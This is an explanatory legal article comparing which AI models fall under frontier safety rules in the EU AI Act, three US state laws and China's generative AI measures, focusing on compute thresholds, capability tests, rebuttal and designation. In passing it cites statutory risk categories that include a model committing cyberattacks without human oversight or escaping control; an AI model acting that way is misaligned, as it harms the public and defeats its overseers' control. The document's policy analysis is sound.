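# Which AI models fall under frontier testing rules: scope triggers in EU, US state and Chinese law

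## What a scope trigger is, and the duties each one sets off

Since 2023 the European Union, China and three US states (California, New York and Illinois) have adopted rules that put safety duties on the companies behind powerful AI models. These duties include attacking one's own model to find its weaknesses and publishing a plan for managing risk. Each law covers only some AI and contains a scope trigger, the legal test that decides whether a model, developer or service falls under a duty. The tests differ enough that the same model can trigger heavy duties in one place and none in another.

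Suppose a small company with $40 million in yearly revenue trains a language model using 3 × 10^25 FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps used in training). It then posts the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, for anyone to download. EU law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP matches the most advanced ones. Unless the company can rebut that presumption, it must evaluate the model, test it adversarially and report serious incidents to the authorities. In California the company has no duties, whatever its revenue, because the model is below the state's threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Chinese law uses neither compute threshold. A firm in Shenzhen that puts the same model, or one a thousandth the size, behind a public chatbot that can sway opinion must carry out a security assessment and file with the cyberspace authorities.

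CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of state and international rules, used estimates from the research group Epoch AI to count around fifteen models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP as of May 2026, and only three above. The EU's presumption covers all of them, while the states' compute threshold covers only the three above 10^26. These are outside estimates, so the counts could be off by a few either way. California's legislators knew about this gap in coverage. Their statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, includes a finding that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in future, and that new legislation might then be necessary.

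### Four kinds of fact

A trigger has to hang on some fact that a company or a regulator can establish, and the laws so far use four kinds.

The most common trigger is the resources used to build the model. Training compute is the usual measure, but a law can also use spending. SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered models above 10^26 FLOP only if the compute had also cost at least $100 million. H.B. 4668, a pending Michigan bill, uses spending alone. It would cover a model if the developer spent over $5 million on compute for it and over $100 million across its models in the previous twelve months.

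A scope trigger can also depend on what a model can do, as the EU's legal test does. Under that test, compute counts as evidence of "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, but the provider may try to show that its model lacks them.

Scope can also depend on a third kind of fact, the developer's size. In all three US state laws, the heavier duties apply only to a developer whose group had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year. Size alone doesn't trigger these laws, so a bank with $50 billion in revenue and no model above the compute threshold has no duties under them.

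China's rules depend on the service, specifically on whether it provides generative AI to the public and whether it can influence opinion or mobilize people.

How a law combines these facts matters about as much as where it sets the numbers. The states join them with "and", so a developer that doesn't meet the compute test is not covered, whatever its revenue. The EU joins them with "or". Under Article 51 of the AI Act, in the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model enters the upper tier if it has high-impact capabilities or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission can therefore include a model that used less than 10^25 FLOP, and no California official has a comparable power.

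SB 53 also contains a rough standard for judging triggers. It directs the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions each year, and to consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple the determination is, and whether outsiders can verify it. A compute trigger does well on predictability and tolerably on simplicity, but worse on verification, since outsiders mostly have to estimate compute. A capability trigger has problems on all three, because nobody can measure a model's capabilities before it exists. This largely explains why legislators concerned about capabilities keep using compute as the trigger.

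### The five laws and where they stand

The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Its fifth chapter covers general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The duties in that chapter have applied since 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), but Article 111(3) gives providers of models already on the market before that date until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission gained the power to fine providers under the chapter on 2 August 2026, a date that follows from Article 113 and that RiskTemplate (2026), a compliance blog, also gives. It can now also demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model and even order a provider to withdraw it. An amending law of July 2026, the Digital Omnibus, did not change the test in Article 51, though the Commission's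 *General-Purpose AI Obligations Under AI Act* page describes the 10^25 threshold as "currently under review".

California came next in the West. Governor Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). It was the first of the three state laws to take effect, on 1 January 2026.

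New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, the RAISE Act, was rewritten after it passed, so older descriptions of it can mislead. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 had a test based on compute cost and a separate tier for distilled models, which learn from the outputs of a stronger model. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, replaced the original article with one that copies most of California's definitions word for word. It became law on 27 March 2026, according to the legislative record at LegiPlex (2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and large developers must register with the state by then. The National Law Review (2026) reports that the registration portal is already open.

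Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the date as 7 July. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the act's disclosure and whistleblower duties begin on 1 January 2027, and its duties to maintain a risk framework and undergo audits begin on 1 January 2028.

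China acted first, when the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services in July 2023, effective 15 August 2023. Article 2 limits the measures to services offered to the public in mainland China and excludes organizations that develop or use the technology without offering it to that public. Article 17 adds duties for services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities" (public-opinion services, for short).

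### What counts as testing

Of the five laws often described as testing laws, only the EU's is one in the plain sense. Article 55 of the AI Act (*Article 55*, artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires the provider of a systemic-risk model, the Act's name for a model in the upper tier, to evaluate it with state-of-the-art protocols. As part of the evaluation, the provider must conduct and document adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model do harmful things. The provider must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents and protect the model with adequate cybersecurity.

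These instructions are broad, and a voluntary Code of Practice gives the detail. Its signatories agree, among other things, to bring in outside evaluators. According to CSIS, they may skip outside evaluation if the model is similar to one that already counts as safe, or if they cannot find suitable experts. The Code also sets deadlines for reporting incidents, based on severity, from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to fifteen for harm to someone's health or property.

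California and New York require a large frontier developer, meaning one above both the compute and revenue thresholds, to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that covers ten subjects. One of them is how the company defines and assesses the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. Neither law requires a particular test. If a company doesn't follow its framework, the state's Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation in California. In New York the limit is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

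So the law makes a company's testing promises binding without specifying what the company has to promise. A developer that commits to months of outside testing must carry it out, while a rival with a vaguer framework has to do less. There is presumably some minimum, since a framework with no assessment in it would hardly comply, but neither statute specifies it. The New York text is slightly more demanding on paper. It requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject, while California's requires it to describe how the developer "approaches" each one. No court has yet had to decide whether the difference in wording matters.

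By the time it deploys a new frontier model, a large developer must also publish a separate transparency report summarizing its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and how far outside evaluators took part. It must send the state summaries, every three months by default, of any assessments of risk from using its models internally.

Smaller frontier developers have far fewer duties. Suppose the 60-person company trains its next model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. It now has to publish a transparency report in California, but the report must include only its website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and output types the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on use. None of these requires testing the model. The company must also report critical safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, and must not mislead anyone about catastrophic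 risk. Under both statutes, however, the civil penalties for breaking these rules apply only to large frontier developers. The wording of SB 53 also covers models from developers below the revenue line, so CSIS is mistaken in describing it as covering only models whose developers pass that line, though its description is close to how the penalties work.

The state laws also cover a narrower set of dangers than the EU rules. They define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or the model's escape from control. The EU's category also includes risks to public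 health, fundamental rights and society as a whole. A developer could comply with California's law without assessing large-scale manipulation, which the EU Code treats as a systemic risk.

Illinois builds on the Californian scheme by requiring large frontier developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance with the framework requirements. This duty begins on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, if that is later. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) adds that the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The auditor has to establish whether the developer did what the law and its own framework require, which need not involve testing the model again.

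The Chinese assessment covers different risks. Article 17 of the measures requires the provider of a public-opinion service to carry out a security assessment under existing state rules and to file its algorithm with the authorities. "Security" here mostly means following the content rules in Article 4, which ban output that incites subversion of state power, harms national unity, promotes terrorism or ethnic hatred, or spreads obscenity or harmful falsehoods. Article 4 also requires providers to prevent discrimination and respect other people's rights. A model could meet all of these requirements and still be very good at finding software vulnerabilities.

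The table compares the five. Its Illinois reporting deadline comes from KPMG, which updated its comparison after the signing. CSIS gives 15 days, but its analysis stops in June 2026.

| Law | Trigger | Main duties | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Chapter V | General-purpose model with high-impact capabilities (presumed above 10^25 FLOP), or designation by the Commission | Model evaluation with adversarial testing; assessment and mitigation of systemic risk; incident reports; cybersecurity | European Commission, through its AI Office |
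| California SB 53 | Frontier developer: has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. Large frontier developer: also has group revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year | Frontier developer: transparency report; incident reports within 15 days. Large: also a public risk framework, assessment results and internal-use summaries | Office of Emergency Services for reports; Attorney General for penalties |
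| New York RAISE Act | The same two tests, for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | As in California, but incident reports within 72 hours; large developers also register and pay a share of the running costs | An office in the Department of Financial Services; Attorney General for penalties |
| Illinois SB 315 | The same two tests | Close to New York's; for large developers, the framework duty and yearly independent audits start in 2028 | Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, with the Attorney General |
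| China, Interim Measures, Article 17 | Generative AI service for the public in mainland China with "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities" | Security assessment, largely of content; algorithm filing | Cyberspace Administration of China and its local offices |

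## Training compute: what is counted and where the lines fall

In the EU and the three US states, a developer's duties usually depend on its model's training compute. The developer has to estimate this figure, and the result depends on the estimation method and which parts of the work are counted. These choices can determine whether the duties apply to a model near a threshold, but they hardly matter for most models, which are far above or below every threshold.

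### Two ways to estimate it

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out two methods and leave the choice to the provider. The first starts from the model. A language model learns from text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token the computer runs the model forwards to predict what comes next, then backwards to work out how each parameter (each of the model's weights) should change. The forward pass takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and the backward pass takes about twice as many. That makes six in all:

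training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The Commission gives this formula for "dense" models, which use every parameter to process every token. Many newer models are mixtures of experts, which use only a few of their sections to process each token. For these, the formula should include only the active parameters.

DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, is a convenient example because its maker disclosed the figures. It has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

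6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

This is about a third of the EU's 10^25 threshold for systemic-risk models. Putting all 671 billion parameters into the formula would give 6 × 10^25 and wrongly place the model above that threshold. The lower figure covers only pre-training, the first and usually the largest stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of text, and later stages add to the total.

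The second method starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the developer gets in practice. One of the Commission's worked examples is an unnamed language model with a billion parameters that took 370,000 hours of chip time to train on Nvidia H100s. At a peak of 989 trillion operations per second and 50% utilisation, that comes to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The 50% is a guess, and at 35% the result would be about 4.6 × 10^23.

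On the same assumptions, a cluster of 10,000 H100s would reach 10^25 in a little over three weeks and 10^26 in just under eight months.

The hardware method tends to count too much, because chips also do work that the Commission excludes, such as testing the model or recomputing intermediate results to save memory. A provider near the threshold would want to subtract that work. It also has to use the peak speed for the precision it trains in, since chips do low-precision arithmetic faster and the guidelines count every operation equally, whatever its precision. Training in 8-bit arithmetic can therefore produce a much higher count than training in 16-bit on the same chips for the same time.

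The Commission allows for some of this uncertainty. A provider's figure must be, in its best judgement, "accurate within an overall error margin of 30% of the reported estimate". If a provider estimates 9 × 10^24, the true figure could be as high as 1.17 × 10^25, above the threshold, and the estimate would still meet this requirement. The provider wouldn't have to notify the Commission on that estimate, but it would have to keep tracking its compute. The state legislatures included no estimation method or error margin in their definitions, so a developer in California whose estimates range from 9 × 10^25 to 1.2 × 10^26 has to decide for itself what to do.

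### Where the three thresholds come from

The lowest of the three thresholds, 10^23 FLOP, appears only in the Commission's guidelines. The Commission uses it to help decide whether something is a general-purpose AI model at all, because a small company can't easily measure whether its model fits the AI Act's definition. Under this indicative test, a model probably qualifies if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or produce images or video from text.

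The threshold comes from a recital (an explanatory passage) of the Act, under which a model with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data should count as general. The Commission calculated the training compute of eight commercial models with roughly a billion parameters and got figures between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23. Its consultation draft had proposed 10^22, as Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes. The Commission raised the threshold because several of its original examples were research models from universities and non-profits, which it decided were not typical of the models the Act should cover.

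The 10^23 FLOP test has exceptions in both directions. A model that only transcribes speech is not a general-purpose model even if it took 10^24 FLOP to train, and a model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP qualifies if it is broadly capable. The test matters for safety rules because only a general-purpose model can enter the systemic-risk tier, so a weather model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP would stay outside it. The state laws probably wouldn't cover the weather model either, at any size, because they apply only to foundation models, which must be trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks.

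The 10^25 threshold dates from the final negotiations over the AI Act in December 2023. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, a commentary on the deal, says the regulation of foundation models was among the most heavily lobbied questions in the talks. It also says the negotiators created the systemic-risk category in the agreement of 8 December, with guidance from the Commission and proposals from the Spanish presidency.

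The recorded reasons for choosing 10^25 are thin. In answers published in December 2024, the European Commission said the threshold was meant to capture the most advanced models, and that training at that level was estimated to cost tens of millions of euros. An EU official quoted in Techcom's *EU says incoming rules for general purpose AIs can evolve over time* similarly said that negotiators picked a number that would catch roughly the frontier models of the day and left companies to work out whether they were above it. Neither explanation connects 10^25 to a level at which models become dangerous.

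The legal scholar Philipp Hacker (2023) objected the day after the deal that the threshold was too high. To his knowledge, only GPT-4, potentially Gemini and perhaps one or two other models had passed it. By May 2026, CSIS counted about eighteen models above it. The rule therefore reaches more models than his objection suggested, though he may still have been right that some models below the threshold needed the same scrutiny.

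The states' 10^26 threshold comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023 and the Federal Register published as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The order required developers to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", a phrase that now appears in all three state laws. It gave no reason for the number, which was to apply only until the Commerce Department defined its own technical conditions. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the order set a lower threshold of 10^23, which has no counterpart in the state laws. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

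By then California's legislators had borrowed the number for SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed. According to an Assembly analysis of a committee-stage version, developers would have used the average market price of cloud computing when training began to determine whether a model met the bill's $100 million cost condition. From 2027 a new state body, the Frontier Model Division, would have set the compute threshold.

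Under the Commission's assumptions about the H100, 10^26 FLOP takes about 56 million chip-hours. A model at that threshold would therefore have cost less than $100 million, and been out of scope, once rents dropped below about $1.80 an hour. As rents fall, a cost condition of this kind exempts more models each year without a vote. New York's legislators removed the same $100 million figure when they rewrote the RAISE Act, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes.

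That left compute alone as the test for a frontier model. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) states in its findings that it aims to track the frontier while "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". Supporters quoted in a California Legislature analysis of the bill similarly argued that companies training models with 10^26 operations spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training. These arguments explain why legislators wanted a high threshold but do little to explain why they chose 10^26.

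### What goes into the count

The AI Act refers to the "cumulative" compute used for training. A recital extends that to work meant to make the model more capable "prior to deployment", and its examples include pre-training, fine-tuning and having a model write training data. The Commission turned this into a general rule that providers should include "all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities", with a list of what they may leave out. The 10^23 test counts only the compute that directly updates the model's parameters.

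Under California's rule, the compute count "shall include" the first training run and any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications" the developer later performs on an earlier foundation model. The New York State Senate used the same words, as did the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. "Include" usually introduces a non-exhaustive list, so the wording leaves open whether items it omits also count.

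| Compute spent on | EU, for the 10^25 threshold | California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Counts | Counts |
| Fine-tuning | Counts | Counts |
| Reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts |
| Generating synthetic data that stays private | Counts, with discarded samples | No wording on the point |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | Need not count | No wording on the point |
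| Training a separate reward model, which scores outputs | Need not count | No wording on the point |
| Failed experiments and exploratory research | Need not count | No wording; hard to fit under "training run" |
| Evaluations and red-teaming | Need not count | No wording; hard to fit under "training run" |
| Answering users after release | Does not count | Does not count |

The two approaches differ most on synthetic data, meaning training material that a model has written. Suppose a lab has a model write 100 solutions to a problem and trains on the best ten. Under the EU guidelines, the lab must count the compute used to generate all 100, since it needed all of them to find the ten. If the lab tries a way of generating data that doesn't work and discards the results, it need not count the compute used.

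The distinction makes sense in clear cases, but it depends heavily on how the lab describes its work. If a lab runs ten pipelines that produce data and keeps only one, it could describe them as ten experiments with nine failures, which leaves out most of the compute, or as one large selection process, which includes all of it. The guidelines require a provider to document its assumptions, so the Commission can at least question them.

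The Commission's list doesn't mention failed pre-training runs, but the general rule seems to cover them. An abandoned run contributes only lessons, and compute that helps only through "lessons learnt by humans" need not count. If the lab resumes training from a saved copy of the model, the compute used up to that copy counts because it contributed to the final model. The state laws would probably give the same result, because an abandoned run isn't the original training run of the released model. If a developer makes several attempts before one works, the total compute it uses can be far above the legal figure.

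Both definitions exclude compute spent when a model is used. Some models now work through a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and users can often get better results by paying for more of it. This reasoning adds nothing to training compute, so it doesn't change the model's legal status. In the EU, the same kind of computation does count when its output is used in training as private synthetic data.

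### A reasoning model near the threshold

The rules are hardest to apply to a model with modest pre-training and a great deal of reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, which labs use to train reasoning models, a model writes many attempts at a task and learns from their scores. Generating these attempts can use a lot of compute before any parameter changes.

Pre-training a hypothetical model with 100 billion active parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^24 FLOP by the formula. In reinforcement learning, the model generates 20 trillion tokens of attempts. This needs only the forward pass, at two operations per parameter per token, so it takes 4 × 10^24 FLOP. The lab then trains on the best quarter of the attempts, 5 trillion tokens, at the full six operations, which adds 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

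The total is 1.3 × 10^25, above the EU threshold, but without the compute for writing the attempts it is 9 × 10^24, below the threshold. The guidelines mention reward models but don't set a separate rule for reinforcement learning. Still, the attempts seem fairly clearly to count, because they are private data that a model generated for training, and the rule on discarded samples covers the three quarters that the lab threw away. The European Commission would presumably treat the model as above the threshold, and the provider would have to notify the Commission and either accept the systemic-risk duties or try to rebut the presumption.

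Under the state laws, this model is far below the threshold on any count. A model ten times larger, with everything else the same, would use 1.3 × 10^26 operations with the attempts and 9 × 10^25 without them, so it would cross the threshold only if the attempts count. The statutes include the compute for reinforcement learning, and the natural reading is that this covers the attempts, since a lab can't do reinforcement learning without them. A developer could argue that a frontier model is one "trained using" more than 10^26 operations, and that writing text doesn't train anything. This argument is weaker, but the definitions don't settle the question.

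The Commission treats everything a provider does to its own model after the large pre-training run as part of the same model's life, even after release. Suppose the provider releases the 100-billion-parameter model after less reinforcement learning, with total training compute of 8 × 10^24, and updates it twice over the following year, using 2 × 10^24 each time. The second update takes the total to 1.2 × 10^25. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The recital's words "prior to deployment" give a provider some ground for arguing that later training doesn't count. The guidelines suggest that it does, since they require providers to monitor compute throughout the model's life, but they don't bind the EU's Court of Justice, which has final authority over what the Act means.

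### Why legislators use it, and who can check it

Compute is attractive as a trigger mainly because a developer can know it early. Large training runs need chips, power and money, which a company has to reserve months ahead. The AI Act cites this in a recital, and the Commission accordingly expects providers to estimate their total before pre-training starts and to notify the Commission within two weeks if the estimate is over the threshold. Similarly, under the state laws, a company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it begins training with the intention of using more than 10^26 operations.

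Training compute also combines the size of the model and the amount of data in one figure, which the Commission calls "reasonably straightforward for providers to estimate". A legislature can write a compute threshold in one line, and a small company can usually see at once that it is far below it. However, a high figure may not be a good sign of danger. The Commission itself calls training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities".

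Reinforcement learning weakens the first of these advantages. A lab plans its pre-training run in detail, but it may continue reinforcement learning for as long as the model keeps improving. In the hypothetical case above, more than half of the compute came after pre-training, and the lab might not have known at the start how much it would use.

Compute thresholds are hard for outsiders to verify. They can apply the model-based formula only if the developer discloses the active parameters and the training tokens, as DeepSeek did. If the weights are public, anyone can count the parameters, but not the training tokens. For a closed model both numbers are usually secret, so outsiders have to work from guesses about chips and time, and their results can differ widely. CSIS, using Epoch AI's estimates, counted three models above 10^26 in May 2026, whereas Brookings' *What is California's AI safety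 law* describes the threshold as several orders of magnitude beyond current models. The Brookings description can't be right if Epoch AI's estimates are even roughly correct, but there is no official figure to check either against.

The Commission is better placed than outsiders to check compute figures. A provider that notifies it must give the figure to two significant digits and explain how it was calculated. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers of ordinary general-purpose models must also document the computational resources they used and give that documentation to the AI Office on request. So if a company claims 9 × 10^24, the AI Office can ask to see the calculation. Providers of open-source models below the systemic-risk tier may be exempt from keeping this documentation. The Commission can still demand information from them, but they may have fewer records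 to provide.

State officials get much less information about training compute. California's required transparency report has seven basic items, and training compute isn't one of them. In New York, large frontier developers must file a disclosure statement with whatever information the new office requires, so the office could ask for compute figures, but only from companies that already accept that the law covers them. In Illinois, auditors will have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the job from 2028, and could presumably check the compute records. But a developer that puts its model's training compute below the threshold, at 9 × 10^25 operations, doesn't have to hire an auditor, whether or not the figure is honest.

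An employee could expose a false compute figure, and California prohibits frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a violation of its act to the Attorney General. The engrossed text of the Illinois act defines a covered employee as one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The engineers who operate the cluster are most likely to know how much compute a run used, but many of them would not fit that definition.

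## High-impact capabilities: the EU presumption, its rebuttal and designation by the Commission

In California, New York and Illinois, a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier model, even if its developer shows that it is weak. In the EU, the legal test under Article 51 of the AI Act is whether a model has high-impact capabilities, and compute is only evidence of them. Article 52 sets out how a provider can dispute its model's classification and how the Commission can designate a model below the EU's compute threshold. The Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, seems to have left Article 52 unchanged too.

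### A test of rank

Article 3(64) (as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu) defines high-impact capabilities as those that equal or surpass what "the most advanced general-purpose AI models" have shown. The definition compares a model with other models and sets no threshold for danger. The best language model of 2020 would have met it, although that model could do little harm by today's standards. If the leading models were much more capable, even a model that can help an amateur break into a hospital's network could fall outside the definition.

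The definition doesn't specify how many models count as "the most advanced". If only the best model counted, almost every provider could show that its own fell short. The plural suggests a leading group, but neither the Act nor the Commission's guidelines make clear whether that group includes a model that trails the leader by three months or by a year.

Uneven models are another difficulty. Suppose a model equals the best at finding software vulnerabilities but is a year behind at everything else. The word "capabilities" doesn't settle whether matching the frontier in one respect is enough to qualify. One dangerous skill probably ought to be enough, since the tier exists to catch large-scale risks, but a provider could reasonably argue the opposite.

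Under Article 51(1)(a), the evaluation relies on "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks". The Commission may specify these in delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation. The article names no benchmark, and the only number in it is the compute threshold in paragraph 2.

In its guidelines, the European Commission expects the required capability level to "change over time, as capabilities increase and risks evolve", and says the Act does not refer to a fixed one. An older set of answers from the Commission similarly ties systemic risk to the most advanced models "at any given point in time". Each stronger release therefore raises the capability a model needs to meet the test, but the compute threshold stays at 10^25 until the Commission amends it.

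As a result, the presumption covers more and more models that no longer rival the best. The CSIS count of about eighteen models above the threshold in May 2026 suggests that some have already fallen behind, though compute is only a rough guide to rank. The Act corrects for this mainly through rebuttal.

### A frontier model below the threshold

Conversely, a lab might find a more compute-efficient way to train and match the best models with 8 × 10^24 FLOP. The presumption would not apply, but Article 51(1)(a) doesn't mention compute, so the model would still belong in the upper tier. On the Commission's reading, its provider would have the systemic-risk duties from the moment the model met that article's condition.

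It is less clear whether the lab must notify the Commission. Read literally, Article 52(1) requires every provider whose model meets the capability condition to do so, however the model meets it. The Commission reads the duty more narrowly. Until a delegated act adds other benchmarks or indicators, it says the duty applies only when a model passes 10^25 FLOP or when a provider modifies a high-impact model with enough additional compute.

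So this lab would have to evaluate its model and mitigate the risks, but it would not have to notify the Commission. It would also have to decide for itself that its model had matched the frontier. A lab that advertises benchmark scores level with the market leaders would find that hard to deny, but one that doesn't could probably go unnoticed for some time. In practice, the Commission can deal with such a model by designating it.

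### Notification, often before the model exists

According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a provider must notify the Commission "without delay", and within two weeks at the latest, once its model meets the requirement or "it becomes known that it will be met". A provider that can reasonably foresee crossing the threshold may therefore have to notify before training ends.

Suppose that on 1 March a lab approves a plan for a training run of 4 × 10^25 FLOP, which will start in April and finish in August. It must notify the Commission by 15 March. The systemic-risk duties presumably begin later, when the run passes 10^25 FLOP, about a quarter of the way through.

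The early deadline matters because Article 52(2) lets a provider present its arguments against classification "with its notification". The lab therefore has to argue in March about the abilities of a model it won't finish until August. But if the Commission agrees before the run reaches 10^25, the lab may never have to carry out the duties.

A provider that waits for real test results would have better evidence but would miss the notification deadline. The exception is a provider that honestly expected to stay below 10^25 FLOP and crosses that threshold only through later reinforcement learning. It notifies late in the model's development, so it can attach actual scores.

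### What counts as a rebuttal

To rebut the presumption under Article 52(2), the provider must show with "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model, "exceptionally", presents no systemic risks because of its specific characteristics. Article 3(65) defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to high-impact capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale through the value chain, meaning the products and services that others build on a model. The impact must come from the models' reach or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

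Because this definition makes systemic risks specific to high-impact capabilities, a provider can argue that a model without those capabilities can't present them. The Commission accepts this argument and asks for evidence of what the model can do or probably will be able to do. For an unfinished model, the evidence can be a forecast of benchmark results based on scaling analysis, in which a lab trains several smaller versions, plots their scores against compute and extends the curve to the planned size.

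The Commission also strongly advises providers to describe anything else that bears on the model's capability. Its examples include the architecture, the number of parameters and training examples, how the provider selected its data, the training techniques, the tools the model will use and its context length (how much text it can take in at once). The Commission couldn't check a chart of forecast scores sent without any of this information.

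The Commission compares the model with the most advanced models at the time of notification, considering how far its compute exceeds the threshold, its benchmark scores and other signs of ability. A model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP therefore has a better chance of rebutting the presumption than one trained with 9 × 10^25. If the leading models use more than 10^26, the first model has had less than an eighth of their compute. That alone supports a rebuttal but isn't conclusive, since a lab with unusually good data or methods could get close to the leaders with that much compute.

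A company with $40 million in revenue that plans a training run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP would have a reasonable case for rebutting the presumption if its forecasts put the model clearly behind the leading models across a broad set of benchmarks. Its low revenue wouldn't help, because neither Article 51 nor the Commission's guidelines on rebuttal mention revenue. Having few users probably wouldn't be enough, because foreseeable harm is an alternative to reach under Article 3(65).

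The company could not rely on its safeguards either. The Commission does not accept that mitigations, whether adopted or planned, stop a model from presenting systemic risk. In its view, the provider must still assess and mitigate the risks, and its safeguards can count towards those duties. This seems right, since otherwise a provider could avoid having to test its safeguards by asserting that they work. The point is even stronger for a model with public weights, because users can often remove restrictions the provider trained into it.

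In principle, a provider could also concede that its model has high-impact capabilities but argue that it still presents no systemic risk. The Commission accepts that such cases may exist but gives no example. An example is hard to construct because the provider cannot use its safeguards as an argument.

The provider must produce evidence against the presumption. The Commission will assess whether the provider's arguments are "manifestly calling into question this presumption", so a close case goes against the provider. Forecasts that show a model level with the leaders on some benchmarks and slightly behind on others would raise some doubt, but probably not enough to meet this standard. The word "manifestly" appears in the guidelines but not in Article 52, which requires only sufficient substantiation. A provider that lost on this point could therefore argue in court that the Commission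 had set the bar too high.

### While the Commission decides

On the Commission's reading, a provider has the systemic-risk duties from the moment its model meets the condition, and filing arguments doesn't suspend them while the Commission considers the case. Neither Article 52 nor the guidelines set a deadline for the decision.

If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end on the day it informs the provider, and the acceptance isn't backdated. A company whose model never matched the most advanced models could still spend months evaluating it and reporting incidents, which is a real burden for a small firm. But if filing arguments suspended the duties, nearly every provider would have a reason to file, and the most capable models could spend their first months on the market without the required assessment.

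Before rejecting a provider's arguments, the Commission must send the provider a draft of the decision, hear its response and give it access to the file, subject to the protection of confidential information and business secrets. The Commission must give reasons for its final decision, whether it accepts or rejects the arguments.

Even after an acceptance, the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, or if it learns that the information it submitted was substantially incomplete, incorrect or misleading. For example, if a lab forecast a score of 55% on a coding benchmark where the leaders score 80%, and the finished model reached 78%, the Commission could change its acceptance to a rejection. An acceptance also doesn't prevent the Commission from designating the model later under the separate procedure.

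The standard for high-impact capabilities rises as the most advanced models improve. This helps a provider that does not update its model, because each new release by a competitor puts the model further behind. The main risk is the provider's own updates, since another round of reinforcement learning could bring the model back up to the frontier and would probably be a substantial change.

### Designation

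Under Article 52(1), the Commission may also put a model in the tier by its own decision if it learns that the model presents systemic risks and nobody has notified the Commission of it. The guidelines treat this as a response to a provider's breach of the duty to notify. The provider's duties still run from the moment the model met the condition, and the Commission may also fine the provider.

Under Article 52(4), the Commission may designate a model even if the provider has done nothing wrong. The model must have capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of the upper tier, judged by the criteria in Annex XIII. The duties then start when the Commission informs the provider of the decision.

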